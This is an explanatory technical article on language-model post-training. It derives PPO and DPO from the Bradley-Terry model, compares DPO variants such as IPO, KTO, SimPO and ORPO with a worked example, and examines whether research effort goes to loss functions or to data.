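# Algorithm work and data work in post-training research

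## What counts as algorithm work and as data work in post-training?

Post-training is all the training a language model gets after pretraining, the long first stage in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge body of text, mostly from the web. Pretraining gives a model broad knowledge but doesn't train it to answer questions. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), the pretrained model Llama 3.1 405B Base is given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It produces the name George W. Bush, then continues with the governor of Florida, an executive order and calendar trivia. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model, gives the name and the dates in office, then stops.

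Developers combine several kinds of training in post-training. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate example responses. Preference learning trains it on judgments that one response is better than another. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains it using an automatic check of the model's output, such as whether the final answer to a maths problem is correct. The standard pipeline for preference learning dates from 2022, and researchers have proposed many competing loss functions (formulas whose value training reduces) for this kind of training.

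### One prompt through the pipeline

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned its model GPT-3 into InstructGPT. One of the paper's sample prompts is "List five ideas for how to regain enthusiasm for my career". Suppose this prompt goes through a similar pipeline.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) starts with a person writing a good answer to a prompt, called a demonstration. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, chosen with a screening test, and built a set of about 13,000 training prompts with demonstrations. SFT trains the model to reproduce each demonstration token by token, using the same next-token loss as pretraining. Developers usually leave the prompt's tokens out of the loss, so that the model learns to write answers rather than prompts.

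The fine-tuned model then answers the prompt itself. Sampling is random, so two attempts produce different lists. One might suggest a mentor, a course and three other concrete steps, while the other might repeat the advice to "stay positive" in five different wordings. A labeler marks the better list. The prompt, the chosen response and the rejected response form a preference pair. To save time, Ouyang and colleagues had labelers rank between four and nine responses at once, which yields 6 to 36 pairs per prompt, and they did this for about 33,000 prompts. Labelers agreed about 73% of the time, so the labels contain a good deal of error or honest disagreement before anyone picks a loss function.

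There are two main ways to train a language model using the pairs. Ouyang and colleagues trained a reward model on them to score responses, then used the reinforcement learning algorithm PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization) to train the language model to produce high-scoring responses to 31,000 further prompts, which needed no human labels. Developers can instead use DPO (Direct Preference Optimization) to train the language model directly on the pairs, without a reward model.

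OpenAI's labelers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model, trained with the whole procedure, to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

### From preferences to a loss

Both routes usually rest on the Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons. It assumes that each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden score $r(x,y)$, and that the gap between two scores fixes how often people prefer one response to the other:

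$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal scores give a 50% chance, a gap of 1 gives about 73%, and a gap of 2 gives about 88%. Adding the same amount to both scores doesn't change the chance, and the derivation of DPO will use this.

To train a reward model, developers look for the scores that make the recorded labels most probable. With $y_c$ for the chosen response and $y_r$ for the rejected one, the loss on each pair is

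$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

The language model, written $\pi$ because reinforcement learning researchers call it the policy, should now produce responses with high scores. Left to chase the score alone, it would drift towards odd text that the reward model happens to overrate, since a reward model is accurate only for responses similar to those it trained on. The standard objective therefore subtracts a penalty:

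$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, normally a frozen copy of the model after SFT. The KL divergence measures how far the new model has moved from it. It is the average, over the new model's own responses, of the logarithm of the ratio of each response's probability under the new model to its probability under the reference model. β sets how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence.

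Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, devised PPO for simulated robots and Atari games. In language models it works roughly as follows. The model writes a response, and the reward model scores it. A further network, the value model, predicts what score to expect, and the difference between the actual and the expected result is the advantage, $A$. Training makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and tokens with a negative advantage less likely. Let $\rho$ be a token's probability now divided by its probability when the model sampled it. PPO maximises

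$$\min\big(\rho A,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, A\big)$$

With $\epsilon = 0.2$, a token with a positive advantage stops contributing to the update once it has become 20% more likely. This clipping lets developers take several training steps on one batch of responses without badly damaging the model.

All this machinery is expensive, because the reward model, the value model and the reference model sit alongside the model in training, which also has to keep writing new responses. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that a little algebra removes most of it. They started from the fact that the penalised objective has an exact solution for any reward:

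$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{Z(x)}$$

In words, the best model takes the reference model's probability for each response, multiplies it by a factor that grows with the reward, and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. The term $Z(x)$ does the rescaling. Computing it would mean summing over every possible response, which is why nobody uses the formula as it stands. But taking logarithms and rearranging turns it into a formula for the reward. Write $g_{\pi}(y)$ for a response's log-ratio: the logarithm of the ratio between its probability under a model $\pi$ and its probability under the reference model. Then

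$$r(x,y) = \beta\, g_{\pi^*}(y) + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. $Z(x)$ depends on the prompt alone, so it cancels. What remains is a probability for each human label that contains only the language model and its reference. Making the recorded labels as probable as possible, with the model in training $\pi_\theta$ in place of $\pi^*$, gives the DPO loss:

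$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\,\log \sigma\big(\beta\, g_{\pi_\theta}(y_c) - \beta\, g_{\pi_\theta}(y_r)\big)$$

This loss is the same as the reward model's, except that a log-ratio of probabilities replaces the score. Each training step raises the probability of the chosen list of career ideas relative to the rejected one, and the step is larger when the model ranks the two in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model can degenerate without this weighting.

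The exact solution multiplies the reference model's odds between two responses by $\exp(\text{reward gap}/\beta)$. For a reward gap of 1, that factor is about 2.7 when β is 1 and about 22,000 when β is 0.1. The smaller β is, the further small differences in reward can move the model from the reference model, and some of those differences will be noise in the labels.

The derivation shows that PPO and DPO have the same optimum if the Bradley-Terry model holds. In practice they can still produce different models, because real training runs stop short of that optimum and the two methods learn from different responses. PPO trains on responses the model has just written (on-policy data), whereas standard DPO trains on a fixed set collected beforehand (offline data).

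### Where the line runs

Algorithm work is research that changes the loss or the update rule. Examples include PPO's clipping, DPO, and the many later variants of DPO. This work can take very little code. In *Lecture 6*, Lambert writes the DPO loss in four lines and describes the variants as often a one-line change.

Data work changes what the model trains on without changing the training formula. It includes screening labelers, writing prompts, deleting duplicates, choosing the ratio of maths to chat, and having a strong model rate other models' responses, which is how the widely used preference dataset UltraFeedback was made.

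The InstructGPT paper also contains a small piece of data work. Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on about a million examples each from FLAN and T0, two compilations of public language-processing tasks. They compared the resulting models with their own SFT model, which was trained on the 13,000 or so prompts from customers and contractors. Labelers preferred the FLAN model's answers to the SFT model's only about 30% of the time, and the T0 model's about 27%. The test prompts also came from OpenAI's customers, which favored the SFT model, but finding data that resemble what users will ask is a large part of data work.

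Several activities fit neither definition well:

- Sampling on-policy responses produces new training data, yet in PPO it is a built-in step of the algorithm, which makes the two effects hard to separate. Rejection sampling is just as awkward. Developers sample several responses per prompt, keep the one that a reward model scores highest and run ordinary SFT on it, so the loss is old and only the data are new, but Lambert's textbook files it under optimisation methods.
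- Training a reward model takes preference data and a loss, and what comes out is a supply of labels for the next stage. Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, treat the reward model as a factor of its own, separate from both the preference data and the learning algorithm.
- Tuning hyperparameters, the settings chosen before training, changes neither the formula nor the examples. It can still decide whether a method works at all. The DPO paper appeared in May 2023, and by Lambert's account no clearly influential model used the method until that autumn, when teams found that it needed a lower learning rate (the size of each training step).
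- Building infrastructure means keeping clusters running, generating responses quickly and scoring finished models. The team behind Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, needed about 18 hours of computing for a full sweep of DPO learning rates, and an unstable cluster stretched that over several days.

How we classify tuning and on-policy sampling affects whether we credit a method's success to algorithms or data. Anyone who counts tuning as algorithm work will credit DPO's success to algorithms, and anyone who counts on-policy sampling as data work will credit part of PPO's success to data. It seems safer to treat tuning and on-policy sampling as separate from both algorithm work and data work.

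### How researchers measure a gain

Researchers usually assign credit with an ablation, an experiment that changes or removes one component and holds the rest fixed. Schulman and colleagues ran one on PPO's clipping, using seven simulated robot tasks and a scale on which random behaviour scores 0 and the best result on each task scores 1. The average score was −0.39 without clipping or a penalty, 0.82 with clipping at $\epsilon = 0.2$, and 0.74 with the best setting of a KL penalty in place of clipping. Some limit on policy updates was clearly essential, but the choice between clipping and a penalty mattered less than the tuning. Moving $\epsilon$ from 0.2 to 0.3 lowered the average score by 0.12, more than the 0.08 difference between the best clip and the best penalty.

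Each of those averages covers 21 runs, because Schulman and colleagues repeated every task with three random seeds. A seed is the number that starts a computer's random-number generator. It affects things like the order of the training examples, so two runs that differ only in their seeds will end with somewhat different scores. If each method is run only once, researchers can't tell whether a higher score comes from a better loss or from the seed.

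Scoring also adds noise. When the Olmo 3 team evaluated the same models repeatedly, the standard deviation was 0.25 points on the maths benchmark MATH and 1.24 points on a version of the chat benchmark AlpacaEval, according to Lambert. The difference between two single AlpacaEval scores then has a standard deviation of about 1.75 points, so a one-point gain on one evaluation is weak evidence that a new loss is better.

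Points here are percentage points. A rise from 50% to 55% is five points, or a 10% relative increase. Papers often don't make this distinction clear, and Ivison and colleagues write "%" in their abstract where they mean points.

Four benchmarks turn up again and again in this literature:

- AlpacaEval 2 has 805 instructions. GPT-4 Turbo compares each response with one from a GPT-4 Turbo baseline, and the score is the model's win rate, as Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, explain.
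- ArenaHard, which Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, introduced as Arena-Hard-Auto, has 500 difficult prompts drawn from 200,000 that users typed into the public comparison site Chatbot Arena. It also reports a win rate, as judged by a model, against a fixed baseline.
- GSM8K is a set of about 8,500 grade-school maths word problems from Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*.
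- MATH, from *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (2021), has 12,500 problems from high-school competitions, and an answer counts only if it matches the correct one exactly.

The benchmarks that rely on a judge model need more caution than the maths ones. When Dubois and colleagues told one GPT-4 model to be concise and then to be as detailed as possible, its win rate on the original AlpacaEval rose from 22.9% to 64.3%. They then built a length-controlled version, which uses a regression to estimate the win rate if both responses were equally long. On that version, the same change in instructions raised the score only from 41.9% to 51.6%. A loss that only makes responses longer can therefore look like an improvement, especially on the uncorrected score.

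### The dispute

In his textbook, Lambert lists several DPO variants and then calls the choice among such algorithms "far less important than the initial model and the data used". Ivison and colleagues reached a milder version of this view through experiments. Of the factors they varied, better preference data brought the largest improvements and the choice of algorithm came second, though PPO beat DPO by an average of 0.7 points when both were trained on the same data. Lambert co-authored that paper, so the two sources are not independent.

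If they are right, the steady stream of new losses looks like misplaced effort. But a new loss takes little effort to try, and anyone can reuse it on any dataset. DPO also made data work easier, as Lambert himself points out, because a team that needs no reward model or sampling loop can test datasets quickly. Small gains may be worthwhile if they take little enough effort, and benchmark scores don't measure that effort. Hardly anyone denies that data matter, so the disagreement is mostly about whether research effort goes where the gains are.

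## How do the many preference-learning losses differ?

DPO made preference learning practical for small teams because it doesn't need PPO's reward model or sampling. The reference model never changes, so a team can also compute its probabilities once and store them, which Lambert estimates cuts peak memory by about half. When Rafailov and colleagues released the method in May 2023, many groups were struggling to build open reproductions of InstructGPT's pipeline, and most open models that were called "aligned" had been through only SFT.

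According to Lambert, teams needed suitable data and a lower learning rate before DPO caught on that autumn. The data came from UltraFeedback, the first prominent open dataset of model-labeled preferences. Two open chat models, Zephyr-Beta and Tülu 2, then showed that the combination worked, and research on DPO took off. The loss had not changed since May, so DPO's breakthrough owed a good deal to the dataset and the learning rate.

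Researchers soon began changing the loss as well. A year after DPO, *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) compared its new loss with eight others.

### What each variant changes

A little shorthand makes the formulas easier to compare. Write $g_c$ and $g_r$ for the log-ratios of the chosen and rejected responses: how much more probable each has become than under the reference model, on a log scale. Let $\Delta = g_c - g_r$ be the gap between them, which is zero when training starts. The DPO loss on one pair is then

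$$-\log \sigma(\beta \Delta)$$

This loss keeps falling as the gap grows, so training always favors a wider gap. Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, traced this problem to the Bradley-Terry model. If people always prefer one response to another, the model can fit that only with an infinite difference in scores, which overwhelms the KL penalty at any β. Real preferences are rarely so lopsided, but many datasets have only one label per pair, which makes the preference look unanimous. Reward models are less affected because in practice they underfit such extreme labels, but DPO has no reward model and so lacks this accidental protection.

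Azar and colleagues posted their remedy, Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), in October 2023. It replaces the logistic curve with a square:

$$\Big(\Delta - \frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2$$

IPO gives the gap a finite target, which β controls. Suppose there are only two possible responses, equally likely under the reference model, and everyone prefers the first. DPO's optimum gives the first response 100% of the probability whatever β is, while IPO's gives it 62% when β is 1 and 99% when β is 0.1. Azar and colleagues confirmed the difference by training on toy problems with three or four possible actions. They didn't train a language model, and they acknowledge that stopping DPO early also limits overfitting.

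Conservative DPO deals with a similar worry by assuming that some labels are wrong. If each label has a probability $q$ of being the wrong way round, the natural loss is a weighted average of the DPO loss for the pair as labeled and for the pair reversed:

$$-(1-q)\log\sigma(\beta\Delta) - q\log\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$$

Conservative DPO also has a finite optimum, at a gap of $\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{1-q}{q}$. With β at 0.1 and 10% of labels wrong ($q = 0.1$), the best gap is about 22, compared with 5 for IPO. Conservative DPO would have the same target as IPO only if $q$ were about 38%, so IPO limits the gap much more tightly at the same β.

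KTO (Kahneman-Tversky Optimization) drops the need for pairs. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, argued that preference pairs are scarce and expensive, while simple approval or disapproval of a single response is plentiful. They took the shape of their loss from prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people judge gains and losses against a reference point. With $g$ for the log-ratio of a response, the loss is

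$$\lambda_D\big[1-\sigma(\beta(g - z_0))\big] \;\text{ for a good response,}\qquad \lambda_U\big[1-\sigma(\beta(z_0 - g))\big] \;\text{ for a bad one}$$

The reference point $z_0$ is the KL divergence between the model and the reference model. Computing it properly would require sampling from the model, so Ethayarajh and colleagues estimate it by matching prompts with responses to other prompts in the same batch. The curve flattens at both ends, so a response with a very high or very low log-ratio hardly affects training. This reduces the harm from mislabeled examples, but it also means the model learns too little from hard examples that are labeled correctly.

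KTO follows Kahneman and Tversky's psychology more loosely than its name suggests. In their experiments the median person weighed losses 2.25 times as heavily as gains, but KTO weighs them equally by default. Its weights, $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$, mostly correct for uneven numbers of good and bad responses. With ten bad responses to every good one, Ethayarajh and colleagues would set $\lambda_U$ to 1 and $\lambda_D$ between 10 and 15. KTO also usually needs a learning rate 2 to 10 times higher than DPO's, so comparing the two requires tuning them separately.

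Other variants removed the reference model. Hong, Lee and Thorne proposed Odds Ratio Preference Optimization (ORPO) in 2024 to combine SFT and preference learning in one stage. Zhao, Winata and colleagues (2025), in *RainbowPO*, write its loss as

$$-\log \bar p(y_c) - \lambda \log\sigma\Big(\log\frac{\bar p(y_c)}{1-\bar p(y_c)} - \log\frac{\bar p(y_r)}{1-\bar p(y_r)}\Big)$$

Here $\bar p(y)$ is the geometric mean of the response's per-token probabilities. The first term is ordinary SFT on the chosen response. The second term, weighted by λ, raises the odds of the chosen response relative to those of the rejected one. Neither term uses the reference model.

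Meng and colleagues also wanted to save the cost of a reference model, but they had another complaint about DPO. A model writes its answers using its own probabilities alone, whereas DPO trains a ratio of two models' probabilities. After DPO training, they found, only about half of the training pairs had a chosen response with the higher average log-probability per token. SimPO (Simple Preference Optimization) therefore trains that average directly:

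$$-\log\sigma\Big(\frac{\beta}{|y_c|}\log\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_r|}\log\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x) - \gamma\Big)$$

$|y|$ is the number of tokens in the response. Without this division, longer responses would be at a disadvantage, because every extra token lowers the total log-probability. The margin γ raises the loss unless the chosen response scores clearly higher than the rejected one. Meng and colleagues recommend a β between 2.0 and 2.5 and a γ between 0.5 and 1.5. Nothing in the formula keeps the model near its starting point, so they rely on a small learning rate, varied data and the general robustness of language models.

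Anchored Preference Optimization (APO), from D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, bears on yet another weakness. DPO depends only on the gap, so a model can lower the loss while the chosen response becomes less probable, as long as the rejected response falls faster. Lambert shows this drift in a DPO run on a small Olmo model. The version called APO-Zero, in the form that Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, give, scores the two responses separately:

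$$-\sigma(\beta g_c) + \sigma(\beta g_r)$$

This loss returns to 0, its value before training, if both log-ratios fall far below zero, no matter how wide the gap between them is. It reaches its minimum of −1 only if the chosen response becomes much more probable and the rejected one much less probable.

### One pair under DPO, IPO and SimPO

Take the prompt about regaining enthusiasm for a career again. The chosen list gives five concrete steps in 100 tokens. The rejected list repeats "stay positive" in five wordings and has 80 tokens, which are easier to predict because the text repeats itself. Suppose that some training has changed the log-probabilities as follows (the numbers are invented):

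| Response | Tokens | Log-probability before | Log-probability now | Log-ratio | Average per token now |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | 100 | −124 | −120 | +4 | −1.20 |
| Rejected | 80 | −66 | −72 | −6 | −0.90 |

The gap Δ is 4 − (−6) = 10.

Under DPO with β = 0.1, the number inside the sigmoid is 0.1 × 10 = 1, and the loss has fallen from 0.69 to 0.31. Training still widens the gap, but the weight on this pair has dropped from 0.50 to 0.27 and will keep shrinking, so the pair has less and less effect on training.

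Under IPO with the same β, the target gap is 5. The loss was (0 − 5)² = 25 before training and is (10 − 5)² = 25 now, because the model has overshot the target by as much as it originally fell short. The next step therefore narrows the gap, even though the labeler's opinion hasn't changed.

SimPO uses no reference model and compares the averages, −1.20 and −0.90. By that measure, the model still ranks the two lists in the wrong order. With β = 2 and γ = 1, the number inside the sigmoid is 2 × (−0.30) − 1 = −1.6, and the loss is 1.78, down only slightly from 1.98. The weight on the pair is 0.83, about three times DPO's.

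So at the same point in training, DPO pushes the same pair apart gently, IPO pulls it back together, and SimPO pushes it apart hard. Only the directions can be compared across losses, not the sizes. SimPO's target is also much further away than IPO's. To reach SimPO's margin, the chosen response's average log-probability per token has to exceed the rejected one's by γ/β = 0.5. If the two averages moved equally, the log-probabilities would have to reach −80 and −104, giving a log-ratio gap of 82, compared with IPO's target of 5.

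The losses also respond differently to length. If 20 tokens are added to the chosen list, and the model and the reference model give each of them the same probability, the log-ratio doesn't change, so neither do the DPO and IPO losses. SimPO's average log-probability per token will change unless the new tokens are, on average, exactly as predictable as the old ones.

### How much the losses share

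These are real differences, but the parts are familiar from one loss to the next. Zhao and colleagues took apart more than ten variants and sorted the changes into seven components:

- Length normalisation divides a response's log-probability or log-ratio by its number of tokens.
- The link function is the curve that turns the gap into a loss. DPO's is logistic and IPO's is a square. SLiC-HF, a loss from about the same time as DPO, uses a hinge, which is flat once the gap passes a threshold.
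- A margin is the amount by which the chosen response has to win. SimPO's is the same for every pair, while Offset DPO's grows with the strength of the preference.
- The reference policy can be the SFT model, as in DPO, or absent, as in ORPO and SimPO.
- Contextual scaling gives some pairs more weight than others. A variant called MallowsPO bases the weight on how uncertain the reference model is about each next token in the two responses.
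- Rejection sampling changes how researchers generate the pairs and leaves the formula alone.
- An SFT term adds ordinary imitation of the chosen response.

Even with only two options for each component, there are 128 possible losses, which helps explain why researchers keep proposing new ones. Classifying a loss by its components takes some judgment. Zhao and colleagues give IPO a margin in their text but not in their table, and either choice is defensible because IPO's $1/(2\beta)$ is both a target for the gap and part of the curve.

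Gorbatovski and colleagues use a coarser scheme with two axes. The first is how a loss scores a response, either by its log-ratio to the reference model or by its odds under the model alone. (They fit SimPO in by treating it as having a reference model that gives every response the same probability.) The second is the type of ranking, pairwise or pointwise. A pairwise loss depends only on the difference between the two responses' scores, while a pointwise loss pushes each score up or down separately. In their experiments, the type of ranking affected results more than the type of score.

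The table combines the two schemes. It leaves out contextual scaling and rejection sampling, which none of these losses uses explicitly. The entries for KTO, conservative DPO and APO-Zero follow from their formulas.

| Loss | Link function | Reference model | Length-normalised | Margin or target | SFT term | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | logistic | yes | no | no | no | pairwise |
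| Conservative DPO | logistic, both ways round | yes | no | finite best gap | no | pairwise |
| IPO | square | yes | no | 1/(2β) | no | pairwise |
| KTO | sigmoid | yes | no | no | no | pointwise |
| ORPO | logistic | no | yes | no | yes | pairwise |
| SimPO | logistic | no | yes | γ | no | pairwise |
| APO-Zero | sigmoid | yes | no | no | no | pointwise |

The worked pair illustrates the ranking axis. If both lists had become less probable, with log-ratios of −10 and −20 instead of +4 and −6, the gap would still be 10 and the DPO and IPO losses would not change. APO-Zero's loss, with β at 0.1, would rise from −0.24 to −0.15, so minimizing it favors the original case, where the good list became more probable.

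KTO and APO-Zero can be the same loss. On a preference pair, with both weights set to 1 and $z_0$ set to zero, KTO's two terms add up to $1 - \sigma(\beta g_c) + \sigma(\beta g_r)$, which is APO-Zero plus a constant. This case is plausible because Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest setting $z_0$ to zero when the model has already had SFT on the same good responses.

ORPO and SimPO are also closely related. Zhao and colleagues showed that when the two responses have similar average log-probabilities, ORPO's preference term is close to a SimPO loss without the margin. In place of β, it has the factor $1/(1-\bar p(y_r))$, which varies from pair to pair. For the rejected response above, with an average log-probability of −0.90, this factor is about 1.7, not far below the β values Meng and colleagues recommend. ORPO came out before SimPO, but according to Zhao and colleagues, researchers hadn't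 noticed the connection. RRHF, a ranking loss older than both, already used length normalisation.

Even SimPO and DPO can be placed on one scale. Zhao and colleagues found that adding a margin to ordinary DPO made results worse, which was odd if the margin explained SimPO's success. They suggest treating SimPO's margin, γ, as an imaginary reference model that rates the chosen response higher by the same amount in every pair. Mixing this imaginary reference with the real one gives a range of losses, with SimPO at one end and length-normalised DPO at the other. Their best mixture gave the real reference model a weight of a quarter.

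Zhao and colleagues added components to DPO one at a time to see which ones help. They trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on pairs built from its own responses and averaged four AlpacaEval 2 scores from two judge models. Length normalisation raised the average by 1.8 points, while IPO's squared loss lowered it by 1.2 and a margin lowered it by 0.7. Mixing the references, contextual scaling and rejection sampling each changed it by less than 0.2 points, well below the uncertainty of a single score, which they put at between 0.8 and 1.5 points.

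The components also interact. Mixing the references did almost nothing for plain DPO but gained 1.6 points once length normalisation was in place. Rejection sampling made no difference to plain DPO but lowered the score by 0.9 points with length normalisation, and adding an SFT term to length normalisation lowered it by 2.3. Whether a component helps therefore depends on which others are present, and all these numbers come from one model and one benchmark. The final recipe, RainbowPO, keeps length normalisation, the mixed reference and contextual scaling. It raised the length-controlled win rate from DPO's 41.9% to 51.7%, although about one point of that came from changing how the learning rate warms up at the start of training.

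### Why variants still appear

Each fix tends to add a hyperparameter, which the next paper then tries to improve. SimPO removed the reference model but added γ. AlphaDPO then adjusted γ for each pair, but to do so it brought back the reference model and added another hyperparameter. *Offset DPO* addressed the strength of preferences in 2024, and *MixDPO* addressed it again in 2026.

Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ξ-DPO*, set out to make SimPO easier to tune. They trained a small model, Pythia-2.8B, with different values of γ. On pairs whose two responses had similar rewards, lowering γ from 6 to 1 raised the win rate from 3% to 49%. On pairs with very different rewards, the same change lowered it from 31% to 30%. β is also hard to tune, because raising it strengthens the push on pairs that the model has badly wrong and weakens the push on pairs that it already has right, so a team can't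 adjust one without the other.

Their loss replaces both settings with a single one, ξ. Let $a_c$ and $a_r$ be the two responses' average log-probabilities per token. The loss is

$$\mathrm{LeakyReLU}\Big(\xi - \frac{a_c - a_r}{|a_c + a_r|}\Big)^2$$

β would multiply both averages, so it cancels out of the fraction, which always lies between −1 and 1. For the worked pair, the fraction is −0.30/2.10, or about −0.14. LeakyReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and shrinks negative ones, so a pair that has already passed the target is pulled back only weakly, unlike in IPO. The ratio and the use of LeakyReLU are new, but the length normalisation and lack of a reference model come from SimPO, and the squared distance from a target comes from IPO.

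ξ still needs a value. Fan and colleagues recommend computing the fraction for every pair before training and choosing a high percentile. They suggest the 90th to 95th for datasets built with a strong reward model, where the gaps are small, and the 97th to 99.9th for datasets built with a weaker one. This is easier than searching over two settings by trial and error. But it also means that the loss isn't fully specified until someone has looked at the data.

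## What do researchers publish?

In mid-2024, Lambert gave his impression of the balance between algorithm work and data work in *RLHF roundup*, a post in his newsletter, Interconnects. He wrote that groups working on open models were building new codebases and had released "(a few)" new datasets, while papers were "continuing to flow". Many people in the field would probably agree, but the impression is hard to check because no bibliometric study appears to have compared the number of algorithm papers with the number of data papers, either in preference learning or in post-training as a whole. The remaining measures are indirect, and they don't all count the same thing.

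### Two studies that come close

*Paper Espresso* (Du, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tracked 13,388 papers between May 2023 and April 2026. Users had upvoted all of them on Hugging Face, a site for sharing open models and datasets. Upvoted papers make up about 2–3% of submissions to the preprint server arXiv. A language model assigned topics and keywords to each paper, and 1,268 had reinforcement learning as a topic. In mid-2024, about 25% of the reinforcement learning papers had the keyword RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback, the approach behind InstructGPT). By early 2025, about 65% had the keyword GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization, an algorithm that scores each response against others to the same prompt).

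These figures show which algorithms are popular, not what each paper contributes. A team that writes a new set of maths problems and trains on them with unmodified GRPO would get the same keyword as a team that rewrites GRPO's update rule. The keywords are also meant to be standard technical terms, and Du and colleagues' three examples (LoRA, GRPO and DiT) are all names of methods or architectures. Using the keyword counts to measure algorithm work would therefore overstate how much of it there is.

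Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning*, sort post-training research into algorithm-centric and data-centric work, but they count papers only by task. They searched about 195,000 computer science papers for the names of 26 datasets and found that maths papers rose from 492 in 2023 to 1,098 in 2024. These counts don't separate papers that changed the algorithm from papers that changed the data.

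For a smaller set of application studies, Jiang and colleagues also recorded where the data came from. Between 2023 and 2025, the share from existing benchmarks rose from 48.9% to 61.1%, the share generated with open-weight models rose from 12.2% to 25.0%, and the share that people had curated or scraped from the web fell from 6.7% to 2.8%. Generating data is also data work, so these figures don't show a retreat from it. The sample also looks small. The four percentages reported for 2025 match counts of 22, 9, 4 and 1 out of 36, so the 2.8% may be a single case.

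In the passages of this survey that explain the distinction, Jiang and colleagues cite 14 algorithm-centric works and 13 data-centric ones. They chose these works to illustrate both categories, so some balance is to be expected. The boundary between the categories is also unclear. Token Cleaning, one of the 14, removes uninformative tokens from the training signal, which is arguably filtering and so closer to data work.

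### Counting the works in a survey of DPO

A larger count is possible with Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, who sort research on DPO into four branches. Their bibliography numbers works in order of first citation, and the taxonomy takes up numbers 42 to 209. The numbering therefore gives the size of each branch:

| Branch | Entries | Share | What it covers |
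|---|---|---|---|
| Data strategy | 74 | 44% | Quality of preference data, type of feedback, and whether labels apply to tokens, steps, responses or turns |
| Learning framework | 49 | 29% | Offline, online and active learning, multiple objectives, self-play |
| Constraint mechanism | 20 | 12% | Reference models, limits on divergence, safety |
| Model property | 25 | 15% | Distribution shift, length bias, falling probabilities, loss of general abilities |

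The 168 entries include one duplicate and the DPO paper itself. A work that belongs in several branches usually counts only in the first, which raises the count for data strategy relative to the others.

By category, 44% of this research is about data, but much of the "data strategy" branch consists of methods whose contribution is a formula for using data. They are classified by the kind of data they can use. For example, KTO and IPO are both new losses, but KTO is in the branch because it accepts ratings of single responses, and IPO because it learns from pairs.

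The 25 entries on data quality are the likeliest place to find real data work, so they are worth sorting one by one, using the descriptions that Liu and colleagues give:

- Eleven change only the loss or the training algorithm, as Offset DPO does with its variable margin.
- Two change only the data. fDPO drops examples when the model's own response already gets a higher reward score than the preferred one. PerpCorrect finds labels that are probably wrong and corrects them.
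- Seven do some of both. β-DPO, for example, adjusts β for each batch and also filters the data.
- Two analyze the effects of noisy labels.
- Three get no individual description.

Between two and nine of the 25 papers are data work, depending on how one counts the mixed cases. So even in the part of the survey on data quality, most of the papers address flawed data by changing the loss.

More data work is classified elsewhere in the taxonomy, where it is easy to miss. Four works on active learning, which choose the pairs that annotators should label, are in the learning framework branch. LIFT, which adds instructions about length to existing training data and then runs DPO, is under length bias. *Chain of Preference Optimization* builds preference pairs with a tree search and then trains on them with DPO, although its title suggests a new loss. Another 25 entries are online methods, which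 are hard to classify as either algorithm work or data work because most of them generate or collect new preference data during training.

Acronyms are little help in sorting or counting these papers because different methods share them. The survey contains three methods called CPO and three called SPO. It also uses GRPO for both Group Relative Policy Optimization and Group Robust Preference Optimization, an unrelated method for protecting minority preferences.

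Changes to the loss still outnumber changes to the data in this survey, probably by a wide margin. This is to be expected, because Liu and colleagues derived their four branches from the components of the DPO loss, so a new dataset doesn't fit naturally into any of them. They list 25 datasets and benchmarks in a separate table, ten of them for training rather than evaluation. Comparing those ten with the 168 entries would exaggerate the imbalance, since the survey set out to cover methods.

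### Ready-made losses in software

Another measure of the supply of losses is how many a software library offers. The usual place to look is TRL, Hugging Face's post-training library, which Lambert had helped to build. In the mid-2024 post on Interconnects, he counted seven loss functions in TRL's DPO trainer, "with more coming". Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer* documentation for version 0.9.4, from about the same time, describes eight, plus three variants (conservative DPO among them) that users turn on through other settings.

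The development version of Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer* that follows release 1.10.0 has 15 options for the loss. One is ordinary SFT, and two methods account for two options each, which leaves 12 distinct methods besides SFT. That number has grown by half since version 0.9.4, and it would have grown more if KTO hadn't moved to its own trainer.

Researchers discovered one of the added losses, DiscoPOP, with the help of language models. If a model can propose workable losses, the number of losses is an even weaker sign of how much effort went into the research.

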